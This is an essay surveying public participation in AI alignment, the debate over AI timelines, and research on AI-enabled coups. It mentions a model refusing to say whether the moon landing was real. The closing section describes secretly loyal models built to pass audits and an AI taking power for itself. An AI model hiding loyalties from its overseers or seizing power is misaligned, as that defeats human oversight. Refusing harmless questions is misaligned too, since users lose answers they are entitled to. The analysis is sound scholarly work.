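Anthropic trains its models with a method called Constitutional AI, in which a model learns to prefer answers that fit a written list of principles. In 2023 the company worked with the Collective Intelligence Project to find out what would happen if the public wrote the list. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports that 1,002 American adults took part, a sample that matched the population by age, gender, income and region. The researchers excluded people who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with anyone, because a pilot without this filter had problems with its data.

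Participants used Polis, the website on which the Seoul participants later voted. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 38 per participant (the paper gives 34, which is the average per statement). Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and irrelevant statements, which left 275. They rejected a statement that AI should report illegal activity, because a model could not do that. An AI agent with email access can now do this, and people would disagree sharply about whether it should.

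The researchers chose among the remaining statements by a measure called group-aware consensus. Software sorted the participants into two groups, A and B, whose members tended to vote alike. For each statement *s*, it then multiplied the estimated probabilities that a member of each group would agree:

GAC(*s*) = P(agree | A, *s*) × P(agree | B, *s*)

Suppose two thirds of participants are in group A and the rest are in group B. A statement that 98% of A and 60% of B support has about 85% support overall, but it scores 0.59. A statement that 86% of each group supports is barely more popular overall, but it scores 0.74. The cut-off was 0.723, so the statement that divided the groups would be left out. The researchers chose that cut-off so that the public constitution would contain 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's own.

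A statement with a large majority can fail if one group dislikes it, so *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) is not quite right to describe the process as a kind of majority rule. But the measure protects only the groups that the software finds. If 5% of participants shared a strong objection and were spread evenly across both groups, the measure would hardly reflect their objection.

About half of the concepts in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public put more emphasis on objectivity and on making AI accessible to people with disabilities, and it more often described what a model should do than what it should avoid. Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The models scored almost the same on a broad test of knowledge (72.3% for the public model and 72.4% for the standard one) and on school mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%).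 The public model showed somewhat less social bias in all nine categories, and it improved more on disability than on most of the others. Raters slightly preferred the standard model for harmlessness, but the difference was barely statistically significant.

The models also behaved differently on contested subjects. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained why scientists believe it was real, while the standard model refused to answer. The public model declined more often on questions about political opinions, so its answers resembled those of every American political group slightly less, by two to three percentage points. The public had asked for impartiality, so it may have wanted a model that represented its own opinions less closely.

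Participants agreed on most statements. On a scale where 0 means that everyone who took a side took the same one and 1 means an even split, the median statement scored 0.25. But participants approved each principle separately, and political disputes are usually about trade-offs between principles. Participants could support both free speech and protection from offensive content without saying which should take priority, and Huang and colleagues concede that they left such trade-offs to the model.

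Anthropic used one of the public's clauses, on disability, to train a model that it released. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) confirms that only one clause was used. The change is small, but it can be traced from a public vote to a commercial product, which makes it better evidence than most under the fourth test. Anthropic did not make such experiments a regular practice, which is why Lorenzo Manuali complains about its 2026 constitution.

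The Collective Intelligence Project has moved towards surveys and tests of models. Its *Democracy and AI* reports that it held six international dialogues in 2025 with more than 10,000 people. It also brought together about 1,000 American liberals, moderates and conservatives to define political bias in AI, and more than 70% across the political groups agreed on what counted as bias. Anthropic and OpenAI are partners of the project, which is currently working with Anthropic to evaluate AI for farmers and for people who need legal help in India. This work may improve the models, but the participants assess products whose purpose and owners they did not choose.

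In the dialogues, 58% of participants thought AI could make better decisions for them than their local elected representatives, an uncomfortable result for an organisation that promotes democracy. Landemore could take this as further evidence that people have lost confidence in elections. It could equally mean that people asked about the quality of decisions do not consider who would have the power to make them.

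### Google DeepMind's mediator

Google DeepMind's STELA project developed rules for language models through discussions with members of groups that developers often overlook. The company published the work in 2024, but there is no public evidence that it used the rules in a released model or repeated the exercise in 2025 or 2026.

The company's better-known experiment, the Habermas Machine, used AI to help people deliberate about politics. Each participant writes down an opinion, and a language model drafts several statements that the whole group might accept. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combines the predictions to pick one. Participants then criticise the chosen statement, and the machine writes a new version. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2024 that their 5,734 participants preferred the machine's statements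 to those of human mediators. People's views often moved closer together, and the result held in a virtual assembly whose members resembled the British population.

The participants never spoke to one another, however. Ovadya and colleagues also point out that the machine does not inform people about the subject, and that someone could pretend to hold an extreme opinion to pull the statement in one direction. Such pretence would be a minor problem in an experiment but a serious one if the statement became law. Google DeepMind researchers returned to the subject in their Knight essay on AI mediation, but the company does not seem to have let such a process decide anything about its own models.

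### Farrell and Han's case for lasting publics

In *AI and Democratic Publics*, written for the Knight series, Farrell and the political scientist Hahrie Han object to the assumptions about citizens behind this work. Supporters of mini-publics imagine people who put their interests aside and respond to good arguments, while engineers often imagine people with fixed opinions that software can combine. Farrell and Han think both groups start from the individual, but most people come to politics through a family, a church, a union or a cause, and form many of their views there.

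They also think both pictures neglect competition. A party that loses an election has to be willing to hand over power, and it is more willing if it expects to compete again with some prospect of winning. This gives rivals a reason to bargain, since each may need the other's restraint later. Members of a mini-public usually never meet again after making their recommendations. They may find a sensible compromise on a fuel tax, but they cannot promise that drivers' groups or environmental campaigners will keep to it.

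Lasting organisations can make such promises because their members are loyal to them. Farrell and Han describe ISAIAH, a Minnesota coalition that includes churches, Islamic centres, rural groups and child-care providers. When the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in 2022, the coalition's progressive Christians were angry, while many of its Muslim and rural members supported the decision. ISAIAH held together because its leaders had met regularly for years and knew what they could achieve together. The following year it helped to pass a large package of social legislation, although its allies had only a one-seat majority in the state senate.

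Their other main example is the algorithm that allocates donated kidneys to transplant patients in the United States. David Robinson's book *Voices in the Code* describes how Americans decided on its rules. The weight given to a patient's age or medical history could determine who lived. Doctors and scientists dominated the debate at first, but they had to include patients and the families of donors, who had different ideas of fairness. The argument took ten years and did not satisfy everyone, but most of those involved could accept the outcome. Farrell and Han call this group a public in the philosopher John Dewey's sense, meaning people who share a problem, recognise that they do and organise to deal with it.

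A randomly chosen panel might have settled the matter in a few weekends, but most of its members would not have had kidney failure, and the patients who lost out would have had less reason to accept its decision. The repeated meetings gave the opposing sides time to understand one another and some stake in the result.

Farrell and Han want researchers to study how AI affects groups like these. For example, political campaigns can use AI to send each voter a different message. This may win an election more cheaply than building a local organisation, but the winner's supporters then have no ties to one another and little reason to stay together when their interests diverge.

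The kidney case is hard to apply to AI. OpenAI and Anthropic release new models several times a year, so a ten-year argument about one of them would end long after people had stopped using it. Kidney patients also knew they were affected and had doctors to speak for them. The people a chatbot affects may have nothing else in common, and those with the most at stake, such as isolated or very young users, are often the least likely to organise, though random selection at least gives them a chance of a seat.

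Farrell and Han also point to the citizens' assemblies that French president Emmanuel Macron convened, which they think failed to reduce public discontent. But an assembly can deliberate well and still fail if the government ignores its advice. That supports their claim that a temporary panel has nobody to fight for its conclusions and, equally, the demand of many deliberative theorists for assemblies with binding powers. In the Taiwanese case that the 28 authors cite, parliament did act on the citizens' proposals.

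The two sides are closer than the essay's tone suggests. Farrell and Han admit that they exaggerated the contrast. They accept a supporting role for citizens' juries and think the Habermas Machine might help an organised group find common aims. They also admit that lasting organisations can be dangerous, as they were in Germany before the Nazis took power. A year later in Seoul, the builders of deliberation tools predicted that most of today's tools would not survive real political incentives.

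### Keeping language models out of formal decisions

Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, object to the use of language models more than to citizen panels. They reviewed projects including several funded by OpenAI grants, Collective Constitutional AI and the Habermas Machine, and found four uses for language models: summarising what people say, combining their opinions into one position, standing in for individual voters and guiding discussions. They asked whether each use serves the purposes of democracy, which include treating people as equals and holding those in power to account.

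Lazar and Manuali's main argument, which Lazar later also made with Cuéllar, is that the losers must be able to check the procedure. Nobody can inspect the steps by which a language model turns thousands of opinions into a compromise. The model might also produce a different compromise on another run, and someone with enough at stake could try to manipulate it. They conclude that procedures for settling conflicts must be simple, secure and open to challenge, and that language models may never meet these conditions.

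One answer is to let people vote on what the model writes. In one of the projects, Generative Social Choice, 84% of participants said that the statement assigned to them captured their view on abortion excellently or exceptionally. Lazar and Manuali reply that people might have preferred a set of statements that the model never offered. As with the wording of a referendum question, whoever writes the options has power over the outcome even when the vote is fair.

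They also doubt that these experiments reveal much about real politics. The participants were discussing rules for chatbots, had little at stake, and had joined a study that encouraged them to be open-minded. Lazar and Manuali suspect that almost any democratic method would look good in such conditions. They add that the obstacle to deliberation is most voters' unwillingness to spend their weekends on it, not a shortage of facilitators. If so, AI would do little to bring about Landemore's continuous assemblies.

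Lazar and Manuali also object to using AI to stand in for voters, because people would no longer take part or learn from meeting their opponents. Lazar later gave this reason too with Cuéllar. The objection does not depend on how good the technology is, but some of their others do, especially the complaint that models invent details and overlook unusual ideas in long documents. The evidence for that complaint comes from models of 2024 or earlier, which today's models far surpass, and Lazar and Manuali themselves expected models to get better at summarizing.

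They do see a role for AI in the informal part of politics, where people look for information, argue and form opinions before anyone decides anything. A model could translate official documents, explain them in plain language or choose news for a reader without stirring up anger. This is close to the work Farrell and Han recommend, because citizens also organise there.

### Whether a model's rules can be coercive

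All these programmes assume that the public should have a say in how AI behaves. In *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, Steingrüber and Baum (2025), of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, ask why it should. They compare two ways of choosing a model's values: consulting ethics experts and letting the affected people decide.

If anyone could prove which values were correct, the proof would justify building them into a model. Reasonable people disagree, however, so whoever chooses the values may be imposing them on others. Suppose an AI assistant refuses to buy meat because its developer disapproves of eating it. The assistant has not claimed any authority over its user, but it has limited what the user can do, and Steingrüber and Baum therefore ask whether the developer is using it to coerce people. Someone who wants to justify democratic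 alignment on this ground has to show four things:

1. A developer can coerce users through a model's values.
2. Such coercion would be unjustified without some special defence.
3. A democratic process can supply that defence.
4. Relying on experts cannot prevent the coercion or justify it.

Whether the first condition is met depends on what alternatives users have. Users who can easily buy the meat themselves, or switch to another assistant, are no more coerced than customers of a vegan supermarket. But if everyone had to shop through the same assistant, its refusal would restrict what they could buy. Governments could therefore prevent much of the coercion by making sure people can choose among AIs with different values, whether experts or the public wrote those values.

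The third condition is also difficult. Democratic procedures contain values, such as equal votes, that some people may reject. People who disagree deeply may also agree only on principles too vague to guide a model. If the developer fills in the details, it is imposing its values again. Something like this happened with Collective Constitutional AI, in which the public approved the principles and left the model to settle conflicts between them.

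Steingrüber and Baum recommend a mixture of expert judgement, public input and safeguards against monopoly. Their point about choice is a useful correction to the idea that every company must hold an assembly before it trains a chatbot. But switching to another AI helps only the person who uses it. If an employer's model rejects a job application, the applicant cannot send it to a different model. Safety researchers also would not want users to have a free choice in every case, because a refusal to help design a biological weapon protects people only if every capable model refuses. When safety requires the same rule everywhere, users cannot avoid the rule by switching, so someone has to justify it.

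In the paper, Steingrüber and Baum also respond to Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov of the MINT Lab, who had argued that existing methods, including Constitutional AI, are not genuinely democratic. They reply that these methods are techniques for putting values into a model, whoever chose the values. Separating how values are put into a model from who chooses them clears up a common confusion, but Schuster and Kilov could still object that companies present the techniques as if they also settled who should choose.

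### The Democracy Levels reply

Ovadya and colleagues respond to several criticisms of this kind in *Democratic AI is Possible*. Their 14 authors include Michiel Bakker, who worked on the Habermas Machine, two researchers at Meta, and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, whose work on existential risk came up at the post-AGI workshops. They propose a scale, modelled on the levels of automation in self-driving cars, for how much power an organisation has handed over:

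| Level | What the democratic process does | Example: rules on how far AI may persuade people |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | The company writes the rules alone |
| L1 | Informs the decision | The company interprets the public's recommendations as it likes |
| L2 | Writes a complete decision | The rules take effect unless the company changes or vetoes them by a procedure set in advance |
| L3 | Makes a binding decision | The company must adopt the rules if it legally and technically can |
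| L4 | Starts automatically and binds | A set event, such as the planned release of a model, triggers the process |
| L5 | Decides how to decide | Democratic institutions with checks and balances also choose when and how to consult the public |

Ovadya and colleagues place Collective Constitutional AI at L1, along with Meta's Community Forums on AI. OpenAI's 2025 study would belong there too, because internal reviewers made the final decisions. Meta's Oversight Board reaches L4 when it rules on individual posts, although it was not designed to represent the public. A high level is therefore not enough, and the framework also assesses whether the participants were representative, well informed and hard to manipulate. Giving binding power to a badly run process could be worse than leaving that power with the company.

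The scale addresses half of Farrell's complaint. He objects that companies consult people without giving them power, and the levels make this easy to see. A company that promoted its process as democratic would have to explain why it had stayed at L1. Ovadya and colleagues argue that the case for moving up is strongest for decisions that seriously affect third parties who cannot opt out, such as setting the safety standards that a model must meet before release. No company programme has yet put those standards to the public. The same argument covers the job applicant whom Steingrüber and Baum's remedy does not help.

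The reply on organised interests is much weaker. Ovadya and colleagues consider the objection that they favour participatory theories of democracy over those that stress conflict, and answer that every theory of democracy describes some way of making collective decisions, so anyone can apply the levels to it. But Farrell and Han are mainly concerned with what happens between decisions, when groups recruit members, make alliances and prepare to win next time. A company could reach L3 with a new random panel every month and still face no organised opposition. Ovadya and colleagues come closest to this concern when they ask whether outside organisations are powerful enough to hold a company to its promises. Those organisations would have to last, and Ovadya and colleagues do not explain where they would come from.

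The paper appeared in July 2025, shortly before Farrell and Han's essay, so it could not include a response to them. Its acknowledgements list comments from Lazar, Manuali, Danielle Allen and Nora Ammann, one of the organisers of the post-AGI workshops. Landemore, Ovadya and company researchers do not appear to have answered Farrell and Han by name since.

People who design public input for AI now distinguish between asking for advice and giving up power, a distinction barely present in OpenAI's first call for proposals. They have not yet found a place for organised interests. The companies have had little reason to look for one, because a users' union would come back with further demands, unlike a random panel that disbands when its work is done.

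Harvard's Ash Center describes Engaged California as the first state-run deliberation programme in the United States and reports that a new law aims to make it last. Farrell and Han would still want to know whether its participants will stay in touch and organise, not just whether the programme will continue.

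## The dispute over how fast AI will change society

Farrell and Han's lasting organisations take years to build, and political theorists and AI researchers disagree about whether there is enough time. The fullest argument about this began in April 2025 with *AI as Normal Technology*, by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in its series. Two weeks earlier the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI progress, had released "AI 2027", a scenario in which AI surpasses people at all important cognitive work before the end of 2027.

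Neither side includes a democratic theorist, but the dispute matters to democratic theorists because the speed of change affects whether existing institutions have time to adapt. Americans argued for ten years about how to allocate donated kidneys. If AI transforms society over several decades, legislatures, courts and unions could work through a few arguments of that length. But if the AI Futures Project is right, the decisive changes could happen inside a few companies between one American presidential election and the next.

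### Slow diffusion or automated research

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from a new AI capability to its effects on society into four stages. A laboratory improves a model, companies turn it into products, users learn to work with those products, and finally business models, laws and norms change. Each stage can only happen so fast, and the last is the slowest. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI to take decades to transform society, even if models keep improving quickly.

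Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's "AI as Normal Technology" compares AlphaZero with self-driving cars, which both learned by practising. AlphaZero reached superhuman skill at chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars have taken more than two decades, because developers could not send a car into harder traffic until it had proved safe in easier traffic. Hospitals have similar reasons for caution. One tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

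The AI Futures Project expects a feedback loop that avoids most of these delays. AI first automates coding, which speeds up AI research. The faster research produces AI that can do all of the research itself, and progress accelerates again. An AI company does not need approval from a hospital or a regulator to use its own models, so AI could advance a great deal before much changed outside the company.

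In the debate *Runaway Superintelligence or Normal Technology?* (Bankless, 2025), Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who leads the AI Futures Project, explained how his team had estimated how much AI would speed up research. They asked researchers at AI companies how much slower their work would go with less computing power. They did this because a company whose AI systems do research 30 times faster than people is like a company running 30 times faster with a thirtieth of the computing power, so the two effects partly cancel out. The team combined the answers with a second method and concluded that AI slightly better than the best human researchers would make research about 25 times faster. The poll is weak evidence because the researchers were guessing about conditions none of them had worked in.

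*Lab vs. Life* points out that "AI 2027" only makes predictions, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor mix predictions with recommendations. They argue, for example, that societies should not let AI developers rapidly scale up experiments on people and organisations. Their slow timetable therefore depends partly on governments continuing to enforce rules that companies would like to loosen.

### The debates and the written reply

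Kokotajlo and Narayanan had already looked for common ground on Undark's *Will Artificial Intelligence Kill Us All?* in November 2024. After April 2025, Kokotajlo debated both Narayanan and Kapoor. Eli Lifland, his co-author on "AI 2027", also debated Kapoor.

In the Bankless debate, Kokotajlo asked Narayanan how he expected the coming years to go. Narayanan replied that the world of 2027 would look more or less like that of 2025. Kokotajlo agreed, because in his scenario AI advances rapidly inside the companies developing it in 2027 but does not transform the economy until 2028. If Kokotajlo is right, voters would notice little until the most important research was over, which is a problem for any democracy that waits for visible evidence before it acts.

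Narayanan argued that computing power limits how well people play chess, but not how well they write, which depends on what they know and is held back by disagreement over what good writing is. Kokotajlo replied that AI would not have to be much better than the best people at any one task, provided it was at least slightly better at all of them. Narayanan asked why such small improvements should multiply economic growth. Kokotajlo pointed to the speed of AI workers and to the Second World War, when the United States quickly converted car factories to make planes. He expected competition with China to similarly lead a president to cut regulations, so that full automation might take about a year. This prediction assumes that Congress, the courts and the public would go along with the president.

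The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* followed that summer. It disputes six of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims: that advanced AI will spread slowly, that its progress has strict speed limits, that superintelligence is meaningless or impossible, that people can control AI without aligning it, that speculative risks deserve low priority, and that distant risks do not need preparation now.

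Its main answer on diffusion is that the boldest users, not the most cautious, determine how fast AI spreads. Hospitals may take years to buy an approved prediction tool, but in one survey 76% of doctors said they used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Another found that the share of legal professionals using AI had risen from 19% to 79% in a year. The AI Futures Project also thinks that only the AI companies, the government and the military have to adopt AI quickly for its scenario to work. Narayanan and Kapoor left military AI out of their essay.

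Narayanan and Kapoor had argued that some restrictions on AI would violate the liberal democratic principle that the state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. In its reply, the AI Futures Project asked whether Narayanan and Kapoor's own concern about AI entrenching discrimination would meet this standard. The question is fair, but the AI Futures Project did not examine the principle itself. John Rawls, who did most to develop the idea, was mainly concerned with religious and moral doctrines, and he allowed governments to rely on the ordinary methods of science. A forecast about self-improving AI fits neither category well, because it concerns facts but experts with the same evidence disagree widely about it. A democratic theorist could have helped both sides work out how the principle applies to such forecasts.

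The other passage is about who gains power from safety rules. Narayanan and Kapoor warned that limiting access to powerful models would concentrate the market in a few companies. The AI Futures Project answered that the rules it had in mind would mostly restrict those companies, or bind the United States and China by treaty, and so would also reduce the concentration of power. The effect depends on how the rules are designed. Bengio had warned in 2023 that even licences could strengthen the companies that held them.

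Despite these objections, the AI Futures Project called Narayanan and Kapoor "maybe 75% allies and only 25% opponents", because both sides wanted transparency, whistleblower protection, incident reporting and international cooperation.

### Why a middle ground was hard to find

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, declined to answer the reply point by point. They thought the two sides did not agree on what the dispute was about. The AI Futures Project considers AI self-improvement the central question, but Narayanan and Kapoor had barely discussed it because they think the main obstacles to powerful AI lie outside the technology, where better design cannot remove them. They admitted that their whole thesis might be wrong, especially if AI learned to improve itself.

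They also argued that anyone who mixed the two views risked contradicting themselves, because each assumes a different account of how technology changes society. A person cannot simply pick a midpoint between a few years and several decades. If obstacles outside the laboratory determine how fast society changes, faster research will not change the timetable much. If they do not, there is little reason to expect the change to take decades.

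Narayanan and Kapoor cited an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, but often for tasks such as transcribing notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up one percentage point from a year earlier. Narayanan and Kapoor also reported that fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used its "thinking" models on a given day, nearly a year after their release. These figures describe AI use in 2024 and 2025, so they are weak evidence of how people would use much better models.

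One disagreement did produce a testable prediction. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams with simple software, at forecasting events such as elections. Scott Alexander, another author of "AI 2027", replied that there was no reason for evolution to have made people as good at forecasting as possible. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that he had misread them, because they count people's tools, including AI, as part of human ability. This makes the prediction harder to refute, because each advance in AI also improves the human team. The prediction has held so far, but only narrowly. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a team of the ten best AI systems was statistically level with a team of ten professionals in the summer of 2026, after being far behind a year earlier.

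Conversation worked better than written rebuttals. Narayanan and Kapoor had taken part in eight to ten moderated conversations over the previous year, and found that people asked simpler questions when they knew an editor would tidy up the recording. In one of them, Kokotajlo conceded that his 2021 forecast had been largely wrong about AI's effects on society, although it was very accurate about the technology. Conceding this to an opponent is close to what the first test requires, but the concession concerned an old forecast and did not change his next one.

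### What the five authors agreed on

In July 2025, Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held a two-day workshop at which participants from both sides looked for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, then brought the group together and wrote a first draft, which the others revised until it represented their views.

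The result, dated 12 November 2025, was Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues' *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025). It sets out the shared views of Narayanan, Kapoor and three authors of "AI 2027": Kokotajlo, Lifland and Thomas Larsen. They define strong AGI as AI that can do virtually everything the best people can do, just as well but faster and more cheaply. Their 11 agreements are five predictions followed by six points about policy:

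| What they agreed on | What they left open |
|---|---|
| AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists | How long that will be |
| Strong AGI would not be normal if it arrived within a decade | Whether a laboratory could build it without long experience in the real world |
| AI could beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 | How much benchmarks reveal about real jobs |
| AI may still fail at simple errands in 2029, and strong AGI will probably not arrive before then | When strong AGI will arrive |
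| AI will matter at least as much as the internet | Whether something far more important will quickly follow |
| Alignment is unsolved | Whether other controls could contain strong AGI |
| Current AI must not control critical systems | Whether people could safely hand over such decisions later |
| Developers should be open about safety and accept independent audits | No dispute stated |
| Governments need the expertise to follow AI | No dispute stated |
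| The spread of AI through the economy is generally good | No dispute stated |
| Rapid self-improvement in secret would be dangerous | Whether self-improvement would cause an explosion in capabilities |

The authors could agree on these points without changing their forecasts, because some of the points are conditional and others are only claims that something is possible. For example, an author who thinks there is a 5% chance of strong AGI within ten years and one who thinks there is a 60% chance can still agree that life would not be normal if it came. Similarly, none of the authors would be "that surprised" if AI could not reliably book a flight at the end of 2029, a prediction so cautious that almost nothing could refute it.

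The timing also made agreement easier. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen gave 2030, 2035 and 2033 as their median dates for strong AGI, up from 2028, 2031 and 2031 when they published "AI 2027" in April. With a median of 2028, Kokotajlo could hardly have agreed that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. They attributed the later dates to recent events and a better forecasting model, not to anything Narayanan or Kapoor had told them.

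The two sides could agree on these policies because the policies make sense on either view. A government that can inspect AI companies will be better prepared for a sudden leap in capabilities and better able to deal with ordinary fraud or discrimination. The agreements exclude measures that would help in one future and do harm in the other, such as restricting who may publish a powerful model.

### The predictions after a year

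The prediction about benchmarks has been accurate so far. By December 2026 AI had largely solved many of the tests that were hard for it in 2025. But the prediction that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029 has already proved wrong in mathematics and computer science. In October 2026 an internal Claude model found, with no human input, the core of an algorithm that refuted a central assumption about how hard some computing problems are.

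The agreement on timing has broken down. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that progress on measurable quantities was running at about 65% of the pace in their AI 2027 scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that by April Kokotajlo had moved his median date for fully capable AI programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead moved their forecasts slightly earlier again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

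On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) substantially revised their forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They now think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. At least two of the five people behind the joint statement have moved well away from the view that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029.

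Their main evidence came from METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times faster, which would put the company five months ahead of the "AI 2027" scenario. Less than three months earlier, the chance of this had been below 4% even in their most aggressive model. The speed-up is also evidence against the joint statement's claim that research would not speed up dramatically before strong AGI.

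The METR estimate also tests the agreement on secrecy. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reports that Anthropic commissioned the study and removed the evidence METR had found most useful, on the grounds that it might help other companies copy the techniques. The company was also about to sell shares to the public. Anthropic let an outside organisation see the evidence, and the public learned the result, so this was not the secret acceleration the five authors feared. But nobody else can check the most important evidence for a forecast that would leave governments about a year to prepare if it is correct. Publishing the details could also spread methods that speed up research, and the joint statement does not mention this conflict between openness and safety.

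### What Narayanan, Kapoor and Lazar have said since

Narayanan does not think Anthropic is close to an explosion in capabilities. In September 2026 he commented on a chart the company had published showing how much of its research work AI was doing. He compared this with software engineering, where many teams already let AI write nearly all of their code. They release software somewhat faster, but they still need people, and it is unclear whether users are much better off. He expects people to keep doing the hard-to-specify work between tasks, and he welcomes this bottleneck because it keeps people in control.

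He is closer to his opponents on policy than in his forecast. He thinks AI improving itself without people could upset that balance, and that this process would be a better target for regulation than the amount of computing power a company uses. Lifland and colleagues go much further and want the whole industry to pause or slow the most advanced development, followed by an international agreement. But both sides would restrict fully automated self-improvement, which the joint statement had said only should not happen in secret.

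In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organisation called STABL on the same day that the AI Futures Project shortened its forecasts. Its first research question is how to measure progress towards self-improving AI, which Narayanan and Kapoor had barely discussed in their original essay. In their first tests, expert reviewers firmly rejected research papers that AI agents had written. The three argue that AI does much better when answers are easy to check than when the work is open-ended. This could explain why AI can settle famous mathematical problems but still fail to write an acceptable paper on AI.

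They also now put more emphasis on institutional reform. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor argued that keeping AI under control did not require drastic policy interventions. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan now say that adapting to advanced AI will require "dramatic institutional change", and that institutions need serious reform to keep serving their purpose. The new organisation counts as evidence under the third test, but its founders do not attribute it to the AI Futures Project. Improvements in models were reason enough for them to study self-improvement, and they had already planned in 2025 to build an early warning system for AI capabilities.

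Seth Lazar agrees with parts of both views. In his 2026 talk, he called it "not remotely plausible" to describe AI itself as a normal technology, because nothing else has come close to it. He thinks modest self-improvement is already happening, though in a "lossy" form. But he also holds that AI's effects will depend on social and human factors as well as its raw power, which is the core of Narayanan and Kapoor's case.

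Narayanan and Kapoor had warned that such mixtures tend to be inconsistent. Lazar's is consistent, because how powerful a technology is and how society absorbs it are separate matters. They say that anyone who shares their causal understanding accepts their thesis, so Lazar might count as a supporter, even though he dislikes the title. He disagrees with them about danger. They expect slow institutions to delay harms as well as benefits, but he expects that slow institutions won't hold back the worst risks.

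### Whether a list of agreements could settle a dispute about power

The joint statement says little about who should control AI. It holds that AI should not run governments or companies, but does not discuss how much power AI's owners should have. Kokotajlo discussed this at length in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. He said that if one to five companies each ran millions of copies of their best few models, about ten artificial minds might decide almost everything, and whoever chose their values would not need anyone else. Elsewhere in the Knight series, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) also criticise AGI forecasters. In *AI as Social Technology*, they object to treating AGI as a solvent that will dissolve human institutions and leave only progress.

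Democratic theorists and safety researchers could use some of this method for factual questions about power, such as whether a government that taxes AI instead of workers becomes less responsive to its citizens. In this dispute, an outside organiser wrote the first draft. The participants looked for their nearest disagreement before their deepest one, and used footnotes to mark points that someone accepted only in part.

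Disputes about legitimacy are harder to settle than disputes about timing. By 2030 everyone will know whether strong AGI arrived before 2029, but no event will prove that a company had the right to build it. People can still agree on a rule while disagreeing about the reasons for it, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls an incompletely theorised agreement. Courts and legislatures routinely rely on these agreements, but these agreements last only while everyone's reasons support the same rule.

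The agreement that AI must not control critical systems could fail because people can support it for different reasons. "AI 2027" adds in a footnote that people might sensibly hand over important decisions once developers have rigorously shown that an AI is aligned or under adequate control. A democratic theorist could support the same rule today because nobody has authorised a machine to govern. If a company produced convincing proof that its model was safe, the safety researcher would no longer have that reason to support the rule, but the theorist's objection would remain.

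A list of agreements about AI power would therefore need to include each signatory's reasons for supporting each point and what would make them withdraw that support. The list would be longer and less encouraging, but legislators could see which agreements were likely to hold once the next generation of models was released.

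## Research on AI and power concentration that draws on democratic theory

The joint statement on AI timelines left open how much power AI's owners should have. Safety researchers Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar had taken up that question earlier in 2025 in "AI-Enabled Coups". Davidson and Hadshar work at Forethought, which studies how the world might change as AI becomes very powerful. The research that followed cites a lot of political science. Citations don't show that political scientists contributed to the work, so it matters how far the arguments depend on the cited theory and whether the theory supports them.

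### Seizing power without accomplices

People who want to overthrow a government usually need soldiers and officials who are willing to obey them. Political theorists have long seen this dependence as the weak point of tyranny. In the sixteenth century Étienne de La Boétie argued that a tyrant would fall if people stopped obeying, and in the 1970s Gene Sharp built a theory of nonviolent resistance on the same idea.

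Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let people seize power without accomplices. A president might replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems that obeyed the president rather than the law. The head of an AI company might train its models to be secretly loyal, so that they passed every test but later acted for that person. If those models helped to build their successors, the loyalty could spread to later models, including ones used by an army. A few insiders might also keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to plan, hack and design weapons faster than anyone could respond. Their proposed remedies include auditing models for secret loyalties and giving several institutions access to the best systems.

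This argument grew out of safety research. In the standard account of AI takeover, people build superhuman AI with the wrong goals, and it seizes power for itself. Davidson has pointed out that the account of a coup is almost the same, except that a small group controls the AI and it seizes power for them. Making that substitution doesn't require democratic theory. In the LessWrong discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one reply connected the two dangers by arguing that plotters would have to trust the AI to seize power without other people to keep it in check, which would make it easy for a misaligned system to take power instead.

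In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), a podcast interview, Davidson drew on *Seizing Power* by the political scientist Naunihal Singh to explain why coups succeed. Singh describes a coup as a coordination game in which most officers want to avoid fighting one another, so they join whichever side they expect to win. Plotters therefore try to capture the broadcasting station and announce that they are already in charge.

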